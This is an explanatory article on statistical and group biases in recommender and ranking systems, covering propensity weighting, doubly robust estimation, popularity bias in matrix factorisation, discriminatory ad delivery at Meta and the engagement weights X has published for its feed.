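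Position bias is the tendency to click on items near the top of a list whether or not they are the best ones. One cause is that people don't look further down. *Biases in scholarly recommender systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) cites a study in which 65% of users clicked on the first result that seemed relevant without examining the whole list. Another cause is that people trust the ranking. The paper also describes an eye-tracking study of Google's results page, in which people looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. A model trained on such clicks learns to favour items that were already at the top, whether or not they were the best. In academic search, this can affect careers, because researchers tend to cite the papers that appear first, and the extra citations then help those papers rank higher.

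Conformity bias occurs when people shift their ratings towards the ones they can see. Someone who would have given a restaurant three stars may give it four after seeing an average of 4.6. Chen and colleagues cite research that found different distributions of ratings depending on whether people rated an item before or after seeing others' opinions. A model trained on such ratings learns to predict a mixture of taste and deference, and can overrate items whose first ratings happened to be high. It's unclear how common this bias is in some settings. For example, Färber and colleagues found no published measurements of it for academic recommenders.

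Conformity bias needs a different remedy from the other biases because the recorded rating is wrong. Even a random sample of ratings would be distorted if every user saw the average before rating. A platform can hide the average until the user has rated, or a developer can try to model social influence separately from taste, which requires assumptions about how people form opinions. The weighting methods below correct for which observations are in the log, so they do not correct distorted ratings.

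### Why dividing by the propensity works

The propensity of a user-item pair is the probability that the log contains an observation of it. For N pairs with ratings y and propensities p, the average that a developer wants is

true mean = (1 / N) × Σ over all pairs y

The average of the observed ratings is something else. A pair with a propensity of 0.8 gets into the log four times as often as a pair with a propensity of 0.2, so in a large log

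naive mean ≈ Σ over all pairs (p × y) / Σ over all pairs p

The two are equal if propensity and rating are uncorrelated, as when every pair has the same propensity. If people mostly rate what they like, propensity rises with rating and the naive mean is too high.

Inverse propensity weighting repairs this by dividing each observation by its propensity:

weighted estimate = (1 / N) × Σ over observed pairs (y / p)

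A pair adds y / p to the sum if the log contains it, which happens with probability p, and adds nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore p × (y / p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y, which is what it should contribute. This holds for every pair whose propensity is above zero, so the whole estimate is right on average.

Suppose 50 of 100 pairs have a true rating of 5 and the other 50 have a true rating of 1, so the true mean is 3.0. Users record each 5 with probability 0.8 and each 1 with probability 0.2.

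| True rating | Pairs | Propensity | Expected number in the log | Weight (1 / propensity) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 1.25 | 40 × 1.25 × 5 = 250 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 |

The naive mean is (40 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 4.2. The weighted estimate is (250 + 50) / 100 = 3.0. Each recorded 1 counts five times, to represent itself and four others that nobody entered, much as a pollster gives more weight to young respondents if young people seldom answer the phone.

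The same method works for prediction errors, which matters more in practice. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to matrix factorisation, which gives each user and item a list of numbers. They kept the usual training objective but divided each squared error by its propensity, so that the kinds of rating the log under-represents count for more in training.

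They also showed how badly the naive average can mislead a developer choosing between models. They filled in a table of film ratings so that every rating was known, then revealed about 5% of them. A one-star rating was 64 times less likely to be revealed than a four- or five-star rating. They then compared two deliberately flawed sets of predictions. One set predicted five stars for some of the one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films.

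| Average error, in stars | One-star films mistaken for five | Four-star films mistaken for five |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Naive estimate | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The first set was about four times worse, but the naive estimate made it look far better, because the films that set got wrong rarely appeared in the log.

In that experiment, Schnabel and colleagues had set the propensities themselves. A platform that randomises what it shows also knows them, but when users choose what to rate, someone has to estimate them. One way is to use Bayes' rule:

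P(observed | rating r) = (share of r among logged ratings × share of all pairs in the log) / share of r among all ratings

The log supplies both terms in the numerator, but the denominator requires a small random sample, like the one from LaunchCast. Without one, a developer can use the known features of users and items to predict which user-item pairs will be in the log, assuming those features explain who rates what.

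Schnabel and colleagues tried both approaches on real ratings. For the Yahoo songs, they used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities and tested on the rest. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 (48%). They also paid 290 online workers to shop for a coat in a mock web shop with 300 coats, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. This time they estimated propensities from features such as age, sex and type of coat, and weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093 (9%). The two datasets differ in many ways, but the larger gain came where the method had access to a random sample. That sample provided information about how rare high ratings were, which the unweighted model lacked.

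### Estimating the effect of position

Weighting clicks requires a model of how they come about. The simplest assumes that a user clicks on a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and that whether they examine it depends only on its position:

P(click) = P(examined at that position) × P(relevant)

The first factor is the propensity. If users examine the fifth place 30% as often as the first, a click there should count for 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 clicks at the top. Suppose result A gets 300 clicks from 1,000 searches in first place, and result B gets 120 from 1,000 searches in fifth. After the correction, B has the equivalent of 400 clicks and is more relevant than A.

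The difficulty is that results in first place get more clicks partly because they are better. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separated the two causes by swapping results. Before showing a page, their search engine exchanged the top result with one from a randomly chosen place among the first 21. They then compared how often people clicked on the formerly top results in each place:

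click rate at place j / click rate at place 1 = P(examined at j) / P(examined at 1)

Relevance cancels out because the same kind of result appears in both positions. Ratios of propensities are enough to compare two rankings, since multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores better. Swapping also disrupts users much less than shuffling the whole page.

They used the propensities to train a new ranker, which tried to minimise

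Σ over clicks (place of the clicked result in the new ranking / P(examined at its old place))

The sum includes only clicks, so the method doesn't require guessing whether a missing click means the user disliked a result or didn't see it.

In simulations, a ranker trained on raw clicks stopped improving as the clicks accumulated, while one trained on weighted clicks kept improving until it performed nearly as well as a ranker trained on complete expert judgements. This held even when many clicks were mistaken. With little data, however, the ranker trained on raw clicks performed better.

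Joachims and colleagues then tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for a week to estimate the propensities, and trained the ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks. For each comparison, they merged the results of two rankers into one list and recorded which ranker's results attracted more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 comparisons against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, lost 48 and tied 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. The gains were clear and took only a few thousand training clicks, but the test covered a single specialised search engine.

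The examination model leaves out users' trust in the ranking. If people look at the first two results equally often but prefer to click on the first because it is ranked higher, their judgement of relevance depends on position, and correcting for which results they looked at won't remove all of the bias. Joachims and colleagues note that a fuller model could also let the chance of clicking after examination vary with position.

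### Doubly robust estimation

A different approach is to fill in the missing values with predictions, or "impute" them. This avoids large weights but depends entirely on the quality of the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from an imputed value g for every pair, then uses the observed pairs to correct the average:

doubly robust estimate = (1 / N) × [Σ over all pairs g + Σ over observed pairs (y − g) / p]

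If a poor imputation model guesses 4 for each of the 100 pairs in the earlier example, where the true mean is 3.0, the guesses average 4.0. The 40 recorded fives each add (5 − 4) / 0.8 = 1.25 to the correction, a total of 50. The 10 recorded ones each add (1 − 4) / 0.2 = −15, a total of −150. The correction averaged over all 100 pairs is therefore (50 − 150) / 100 = −1, and the estimate is 4.0 − 1 = 3.0.

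Suppose the guesses are perfect but the developer wrongly believes every propensity is 0.5. Then y − g is zero for every observed pair, so the correction is also zero and the estimate is again 3.0. Plain weighting with the same wrong propensities would give 4.2. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the guesses are right.

With both mistakes at once, the fives add 80 and the ones subtract 60, so the estimate is 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2, no better than the naive mean. In practice, neither the propensities nor the guesses are exactly right. Still, according to *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025), doubly robust methods have performed better than earlier corrections. Good guesses also make the estimate steadier, because large weights then multiply small differences.

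### Randomised exposure

The most direct solution is to collect some data without the bias. If a platform shows randomly chosen items to a random sample of users and gets a response each time, every user-item pair has the same propensity and a plain average of the responses is unbiased. Chen and colleagues describe this as straightforward and effective, but say that users get worse recommendations and the platform earns less.

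Platforms don't need much random data. Marlin and colleagues estimated their probabilities from 400 listeners who had each rated only ten randomly chosen songs, and those 4,000 ratings made the model far more accurate for thousands of other people. They also tried having the model learn the probabilities mostly from the log, with the random sample as a starting point. This was more accurate than ignoring the problem but far less accurate than fixing the probabilities in advance. The model tended to fit the data by treating nearly all the missing ratings as two stars. The same log could result if people disliked most songs and rarely rated the ones they disliked, or if they liked most songs and rarely bothered to rate them.

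Random data are expensive to collect, so researchers keep reusing the same few sets. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) still uses the Yahoo songs as one of its six datasets. For others, the researchers built test sets from ordinary logs so that each item appears equally often, to imitate random recommendation. This removes the advantage of popular items, but the users still chose what to rate, so it is a weaker check than asking people to rate items they didn't choose.

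### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Propensity weighting now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) used the coat ratings again and confirmed that testing a model on coats users chose themselves gives results far from those on randomly assigned coats. The paper's own correction, based on information theory, came closer to the random-sample results on two measures than the alternatives tested, including propensity weighting. These findings come from one small dataset collected in a mock shop.

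Other researchers have tried to avoid using propensities. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) first models how items got their positions, then includes the unexplained variation in a model of clicks. The method outperformed earlier position corrections on both benchmark and industrial data. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, object that existing methods mainly address position and can't measure how much bias remains. They estimate how much bias has entered the relevance scores and penalise it during training. Their ranker improved most where position bias and trust in the top results interacted strongly.

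Results on simulated clicks need particular caution because whoever writes the simulation decides how the users behave. If the simulated users follow the examination model, a correction based on that model will do well. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) notes that DLA, an established method, works on synthetic clicks but does less well on a large log of real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers suspect that the examination model is at fault, since the chance of a click on one result also depends on the quality of the whole list, so they add a second propensity for each search.

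### Where the weights fail

Small propensities make estimates vary widely between logs. The method is right on average, but a developer has only one log, so the estimate may be far off. Suppose that in the example with 100 pairs, users record a 1 with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. The log will contain one such rating on average, and it will count 50 times. More than a third of logs will contain none, and the estimate will then be about 2.5. With two such ratings it will be about 3.5, and with three about 4.0.

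The usual fix is clipping, which sets a minimum for the propensities. With a minimum of 0.1, each recorded 1 counts ten times, and the estimate stays between 2.5 and 2.8 whether the log contains none or three of them. The clipped estimate varies less but is too low on average. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, clipping helped when there was little data, so a small known bias can be preferable to an estimate that varies a lot.

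Wrong propensities bring the bias back. If the estimated propensity of a pair differs from the true one, the pair's average contribution is

y × (true propensity / estimated propensity)

Estimating a propensity at half its true value gives the pair twice the weight it should have, and estimating it at twice its true value gives the pair half. Underestimates also cause more instability because they produce larger weights. Consistent with this, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable but underestimating them could do harm. In tests by Schnabel and colleagues, weighted estimates were never worse than naive ones, even with poor propensities. But they had made the propensities worse by shrinking the random sample while the model of who rates what remained correct, so their result is no guarantee for a developer whose model is wrong.

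Weighting can't correct for items that a user could never have seen. Their propensity is zero, so the log contains no observations of them to weight. For example, if a platform's retrieval step never picks folk music for a certain user, that user's clicks can't be used to learn whether they would like it, however they are reweighted. The platform has to show them some, or predict their reaction from that of similar users, which works only if the similarity extends to folk music.

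Hidden causes are harder to detect. Suppose people hear about films from friends who know their taste. A friend's recommendation makes them more likely to watch a film and to enjoy it, but the platform has no record of it. Among users who look identical in the data, those who watched the film will like it more than the rest would, and weights based on the recorded features won't correct for this. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* describes two responses from earlier research. One is to assume that the true propensities lie within some range around the estimates and train the model for the worst case in that range, though someone has to choose the range. The other is to add data from a randomised experiment, which avoids the guess but is very expensive.

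### Accurate preferences and unequal groups

All these methods aim to estimate accurately what users like, but they can leave group disparities untouched. In the music app discussed earlier, women made 30% of the tracks but accounted for 20% of past listening. Suppose a careful correction for earlier playlists shows that users would choose women's tracks 24% of the time from a fair selection. A recommender that matches this figure is unbiased by the statistical standard but still gives women less than their share of the catalogue. If listeners avoid some of these tracks out of prejudice, the corrected estimate will capture the effect of that prejudice more accurately.

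Ranking can also turn a small difference in predicted preference into a large difference in attention. De Pasquale and colleagues note that even a perfect predictor doesn't lead to a fair allocation of attention, because people concentrate on the top of the list. In the main simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the chance that a user examines a result is one divided by its rank. Under that model, if a listener has a 51% chance of enjoying one song and a 50% chance of enjoying another, the first song is ranked higher and gets twice the attention. When one group's songs are slightly less popular on average, its musicians can therefore lose much more exposure than the difference in taste would suggest, even if the scores are accurate.

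## How learned recommenders favour popular items and some groups

A model can give popular items a larger share of its recommendations than they have of the interactions in its training data. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a matrix factorisation model on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of the interactions in the data but filled more than 99.7% of the places in the model's recommendations. The top 0.6% of items filled more than 63% of those places.

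### Why small models learn popularity first

Lin and colleagues trace the extra skew partly to the model's dimensions, meaning the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each user and item. They took the table of all predicted scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and split it into layers using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

score = σ₁ × (user's weight 1 × item's weight 1) + σ₂ × (user's weight 2 × item's weight 2) + …

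Each σ gives the strength of a layer, and the strongest comes first. A model with 50 dimensions can produce at most 50 layers.

Suppose Ann has played a hit and a folk song, and Ben has played the same hit and a metal song. If we write 1 for "played" and 0 for "not played", we can split their log into two layers.

| | Hit | Folk song | Metal song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, both listeners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
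| Layer 2, Ann | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer 2, Ben | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The layers add up to exactly the log. Layer 1 is the same for both listeners and proportional to the number of plays (two, one and one), while layer 2 contains all the differences between Ann's taste and Ben's. A one-dimensional model can keep only one layer, and keeping layer 1 leaves the smallest squared error. The model therefore ranks the hit first for both listeners and doesn't distinguish the one who likes folk.

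Popularity appears in the first layer because a single layer has to use the same item weights for everyone, scaled up or down for each user. Ann and Ben pull the weights of the folk and metal songs in opposite directions, but both pull the hit's weight up. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in three types of model trained on three real datasets. The cosine similarity between the first layer's item weights and the items' popularity was always above 0.98, where 1 means the two are exactly proportional.

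They also proved a lower bound. If the popularity of the item in place g falls in proportion to 1/g^α, with α above 2, and the model has enough capacity, then

cosine similarity ≥ √[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)], where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

At α = 3, where the second item gets an eighth as many interactions as the first, the bound is about 0.89. It approaches 1 as popularity becomes more concentrated.

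Ordinary training makes the first layer too strong relative to the others in two ways. Developers keep the number of dimensions low to save memory and avoid overfitting, which removes the weaker layers. Training by small corrections also builds up the strongest layer fastest, so the weaker ones are often incomplete when training stops. If layer 2 has reached only 40% of its strength, Ann's scores are 1 for the hit, 0.7 for the folk song and 0.3 for the metal song, although she played the first two equally. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, Lin and colleagues found that models with fewer dimensions recommended popular films more. The skew towards popular films was worst early in training and still pronounced at the end.

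### Measuring popularity bias

In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Music, point out that measures of popularity bias answer different questions. Average recommendation popularity is the mean number of past interactions with the recommended items. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue:

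Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) × rᵢ / (n × Σ rᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, sorted from least to most recommended, and rᵢ is how often the system recommends the item in place i. If an app with four songs recommends them 5, 5, 10 and 80 times, the Gini is (−15 − 5 + 10 + 240) / 400, or about 0.58. If it recommended each song 25 times, the Gini would be zero.

These two measures can disagree. An app that recommended one obscure song to everybody would have a very high Gini and a very low average popularity. Neither shows whether the users wanted hits, so a third measure, popularity lift, compares each user's recommendations with their history:

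lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

If a listener's past songs average 400 plays and the recommended ones average 600, the lift is 0.5. But the lift can be zero even when the recommendations are a poor match. For example, someone who plays only chart hits and obscure demos could be recommended only moderately popular songs with the same average play count. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of popularity in a user's history with the distribution in the recommendations.

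*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) describes another test, adapted from research on group fairness. The system should recommend the same share of the niche items a user would like as of the popular items they would like. If it recommends 40% of the hits a listener would enjoy but only 10% of the niche songs they would enjoy, it fails the test.

Ordinary accuracy tests can reward popularity bias, because the test log also consists mostly of popular items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes filling gaps in the test data with a language model's judgements. To check whether this helps, the researchers rank recommenders by accuracy and by the average popularity of the items they recommend, then compare the two rankings. If the rankings become less alike once the gaps are filled, the test depends less on popularity.

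### When recommending popular items is good service

Researchers disagree about when favouring popular items is a fault. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 88 papers for *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* and found no single definition of the term. Some researchers object only when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Others count any emphasis on popular items as bias, and many papers treat it as a problem in itself.

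There is a good case for recommending popular items, which may be popular because they are better or cheaper than the alternatives. Few people object to newspapers' bestseller lists. Popular items are also a sensible choice for new users whose tastes the system has not yet learned. A list of only obscure items can put people off, and Netflix has used unpersonalised popularity as one factor in its video ranking.

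People can usually find bestsellers without help, and a shop gains little by recommending something the customer would have bought anyway. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite a large field test at a North American retailer in which a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so sales became less diverse overall. Popularity is also a poor sign of quality when outrage or fake accounts produce it.

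The survey proposes that a recommender has popularity bias when its focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms someone involved. Under this definition, a bestseller list is not biased merely because it favours popular items, but nobody can compute the harm from a log alone. The survey found that research on the subject consisted almost entirely of computational experiments, which rely on assumptions about how people would respond to less popular items. Researchers can use a Gini coefficient to show that an app departs from a stated standard, but they need to ask listeners or run a live test to find out whether listeners mind.

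The connection with fairness is also weaker than many papers imply. Fifty-nine of the 88 papers address fairness in some way. But promoting obscure artists at random doesn't correct an injustice, since some are obscure because few people like their music. Klimashevskaia and colleagues argue that a fairness claim has to identify who lacked a fair chance and why, for example because a group of musicians historically had less access to a broad audience.

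### Uneven service for users and creators

People with common tastes get better recommendations from a model that learns popularity first. Suppose three listeners, including Ann, play the hit and the folk song, and only Ben plays the hit and the metal song. A one-dimensional model correctly ranks folk above metal for Ann, with scores of about 0.88 and 0.19. It also ranks folk above metal for Ben, with scores of about 0.57 and 0.12, although he has played the metal song and not the folk song. If a minority social group's tastes differ from the majority's, the model can serve that group worse in the same way, even if it has no data on group membership.

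Studies surveyed by Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that such gaps exist in practice. Researchers have found that the effects of popularity bias vary with users' age, gender and language. In one study, recommendations of places to visit became less useful for locals but not for tourists, who presumably have more use for the famous sights. Most of this evidence comes from logs, so it shows differences in how well a system predicts behaviour, not necessarily in how satisfied people are.

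In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) studied author gender by combining library records with reading data from Amazon, BookCrossing and Goodreads. Among books whose author's gender they could identify, women had written an average of 39% to 45% of those in a user's profile, depending on the dataset.

What the recommenders did with these profiles depended on the type of feedback. On Goodreads, four algorithms that used only the fact that someone had interacted with a book gave women 42% to 49% of the places on average, close to the 45% in users' profiles. Two algorithms that used star ratings gave them 36% and 40%. To see how far each reader's own habits carried over, Ekstrand and Kluver fitted the equation

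log-odds of a woman author in the recommendations = b + s × log-odds of a woman author in the profile

If b = 0 and s = 1, the recommended list has the same share of books by women as the reader's profile. If b = 0 and s = 0.5, a reader whose profile is 80% books by women gets a list that is 67% books by women. The value of s was above 0.5 for most of the algorithms that ignored ratings. For those that used ratings, s was small and b was negative, so a reader with an evenly balanced profile would get more books by men than by women.

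Ekstrand and Kluver don't say what share of recommended books should be by women. Readers chose books by women more often than a random draw from the catalogue would have, so a list that matches their habits has fewer books by women than by men, but a larger share by women than the catalogue has. The study treats gender as binary because the library data do. The BookCrossing dataset is small enough that one algorithm gave almost the same recommendations to everyone.

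### Job and housing adverts

The stakes are higher when the recommended item is a job or a home. Facebook runs an auction among adverts for each available place in a user's feed. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated chance of the desired action + quality score

An advertiser can choose a balanced audience and still reach mostly men if Facebook predicts that men are more likely to take the desired action, such as clicking.

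For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, keeping the targeting the same while varying the text, picture or budget. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, and others one that was about 51% Black.

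Ali and colleagues identified two causes, price and Facebook's estimate of relevance. The same advert's audience was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, which suggests that women cost more to reach. To test the role of relevance, the researchers made pictures at least 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square. The audience still differed depending on the hidden picture. Users had nothing to react to, so software must have classified the picture. The researchers ran their own adverts, set to attract clicks, so the percentages don't describe job adverts on Facebook in general.

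The campaign group Global Witness later found similar results with real job adverts. Men made up 96% of those who saw an advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted that this research established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) that France's rights watchdog also found indirect discrimination that October, and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected the ruling.

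In the United States, Meta settled a housing discrimination case in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, stopped offering one of its audience-building tools for housing adverts and agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System. Court oversight was set to run until June 27, 2026, according to the department's announcement of the compliance targets, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta also restricts targeting for housing, employment and financial adverts. Its developer guide, *Ads and Commerce*, states that the settings for these adverts include all genders and generally all ages from 18 up. Restricting targeting isn't enough, because Ali and colleagues found skewed audiences without any targeting by sex or race.

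The new system works while an advert is running. It estimates each group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience has recently seen, then compares this with the group's share of the views of the advert in question. Meta calls the difference "variance":

variance = ½ × Σ over groups |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but the advert has gone 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shrink the gap. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

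Meta met its targets for May to August 2024. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the variance by sex was at most 10% for 95.1% of housing adverts with more than 1,000 views, against a target of 91.7%. For estimated race, the figure was 85.5%, against a target of 81.0%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, calculated these figures itself, but from data that Meta had already aggregated.

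Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of adverts for things like golf, a hair product and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts with the system on. This makes those adverts look closer to the target than they may have been, but it can't explain why their audiences became so much more alike.

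With the system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advert. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta can meet the targets by "leveling down" in this way. The targets count views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have zero variance. They also give small and large adverts equal weight. In a sample of political adverts that Imana and colleagues used for illustration, exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all views.

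Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing, and the company later extended it to employment and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair advert's views when Imana and colleagues ran it without a label, 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing. They also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. Much of the lost reach therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

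### Fairness of exposure

How far a ranking magnifies small differences in merit depends on how quickly attention falls down the list. Researchers often assume that an item in place k gets

exposure = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

Suppose the first place in a ranking gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.63. If song A has a relevance of 0.80 and song B has 0.79, sorting by relevance always puts A first. B then gets 37% less exposure, although it is only about 1% less relevant.

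Under fairness of exposure, items or groups of items should get attention in proportion to their merit. The two places have a total exposure of 1.63, of which A should get 0.80 / 1.59, or 50.3%. No fixed order achieves this, but the app can vary the order from one visit to the next. If it puts A first 51.4% of the time, A gets an expected exposure of 0.821 and B gets 0.810, in proportion to their relevance. This has little effect on listeners, since the sum of relevance times exposure falls from 1.298 to 1.297, or by about 0.14%.

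Proportional exposure can't always be achieved. If B's relevance were 0.40, A should get two-thirds of the attention, but it would get only 61% even if it were always ranked first. The standard also assumes the relevance scores are correct. If the log under-records how much people like B, B will get too little exposure, so a developer may need to correct the log first, for instance with propensity weighting. Someone who thinks the scores reflect past discrimination might instead demand equal exposure for each group, which reduces accuracy more the further apart the scores are.

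### Gains and costs of the remedies

Lin and colleagues reduce popularity bias during training by adding a penalty on the strength of the first layer:

loss = usual prediction error + β × σ₁²

A larger β weakens the layer that contains popularity and leaves the others mostly unchanged. Calculating σ₁ from the full table would be far too slow, but adding up each item's scores approximates the first layer's item weights. With this shortcut, the penalty added 1% to 7% to training time on three datasets.

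Causal adjustment starts from a diagram of assumed causes and effects. For example, popularity might affect a prediction both directly and through the user's real interest in the item. The developer estimates the unwanted effect and removes it from the score. Lin and colleagues object that hidden causes, such as an advertising campaign, can make such diagrams wrong.

They compared their penalty with two causal methods, PDA and MACR, and an earlier penalty, Zerosum. The table shows how much ranking accuracy changed relative to plain matrix factorisation, using a measure that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. Gowalla is a dataset of places people visited. In the "balanced" tests, every item appears equally often.

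| Method | MovieLens, ordinary | MovieLens, balanced | Gowalla, ordinary | Gowalla, balanced | Yahoo, random songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerosum | −7.4% | −5.3% | −10.1% | −3.9% | −0.1% |
| MACR | +4.5% | +10.5% | −6.3% | +24.4% | +0.6% |
| PDA | +3.2% | +11.5% | +8.5% | +54.1% | +1.3% |
| Lin and colleagues' penalty | +8.0% | +17.1% | +13.6% | +60.5% | +1.8% |

The balanced tests favour any method that recommends fewer popular items, so the large gains there overstate the benefit. On the Yahoo ratings of random songs, no method gained more than 2%, although plain matrix factorisation already scored 0.667 out of 1, which left less room for improvement. Still, reducing popularity bias didn't generally reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues' penalty scored lower than the plain model only on the ordinary test for Globo, another of their seven datasets, by 1.6%. Increasing β raised accuracy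 at first and then lowered it, which supports the view that popularity contains some information about quality.

Re-ranking rearranges a model's list of recommendations without changing the model. Ekstrand and Kluver used it to balance book recommendations by author gender. Their simplest method goes down the list once and discards any book that would worsen the balance between men and women. A second method fills each place with the highest-ranked remaining book that doesn't worsen the balance, so a book it passes over can still appear later. For algorithms that ignored ratings, the simple method reduced accuracy by 4% to 15% and the second by 2% to 8%. Results varied more for algorithms that used ratings, and in the worst case the second method reduced accuracy by 23%.

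Their third method aims for the balance in each reader's own profile instead of an even split. It reduced accuracy by at most about 4% for the algorithms that ignored ratings, and in one case slightly improved it. Schirmer and colleagues take a similar approach to popularity. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to popularity, then shifts each user's numbers along it by an amount that depends on how far the recommendations seem to depart from that user's history. Without retraining the model, it can recommend more hits to a fan of chart music and fewer to a jazz collector. In tests on several datasets, it brought recommendations closer to users' habits while preserving their quality.

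Matching each user's history is cheap partly because it changes so little, and it preserves any skew that earlier recommendations left in that history.

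## What engagement-ranking feeds amplify

Engagement ranking puts a post near the top of a feed if the user is likely to react to it. People react to posts that infuriate them as well as to posts they value, so a feed can be trained on accurate data, predict every reaction correctly and still show people posts they would rather not see. Judged by users' stated preferences, such a feed can be biased because it ranks posts by likely reactions.

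X's feed ranks each post by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it or take other actions. The company chooses the weights, which determine how much a reply counts compared with a like.

### The weights X has published

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) released part of its ranking code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that an accompanying file gave a like half the weight of a retweet, a reply 27 times the weight, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times the weight. Twitter soon changed these weights, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) lists a reply at 13.5, half its earlier weight.

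In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that Twitter's published code didn't include the ranking formula. Engineers change the formula's weights often and store them separately, so a company can publish its code without the numbers that determine what the feed promotes.

In January 2026, X released the first version of its transformer-based system, which builds on the language model Grok. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* explains that the weights were still missing in May because they were in a settings module that X hadn't released. X added the working values on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

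| Published weights | Like | Reply | Reply ÷ like |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| Revised 2023 version | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| August 2026, original posts by mutual follows | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

The August figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the new code. The model now makes about sixty predictions for each post, up from the fifteen in X's May description. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting the post has a weight of −234. According to Social Media Today, Business Insider also read the code and found the same weights as the walkthrough for replies and copied links.

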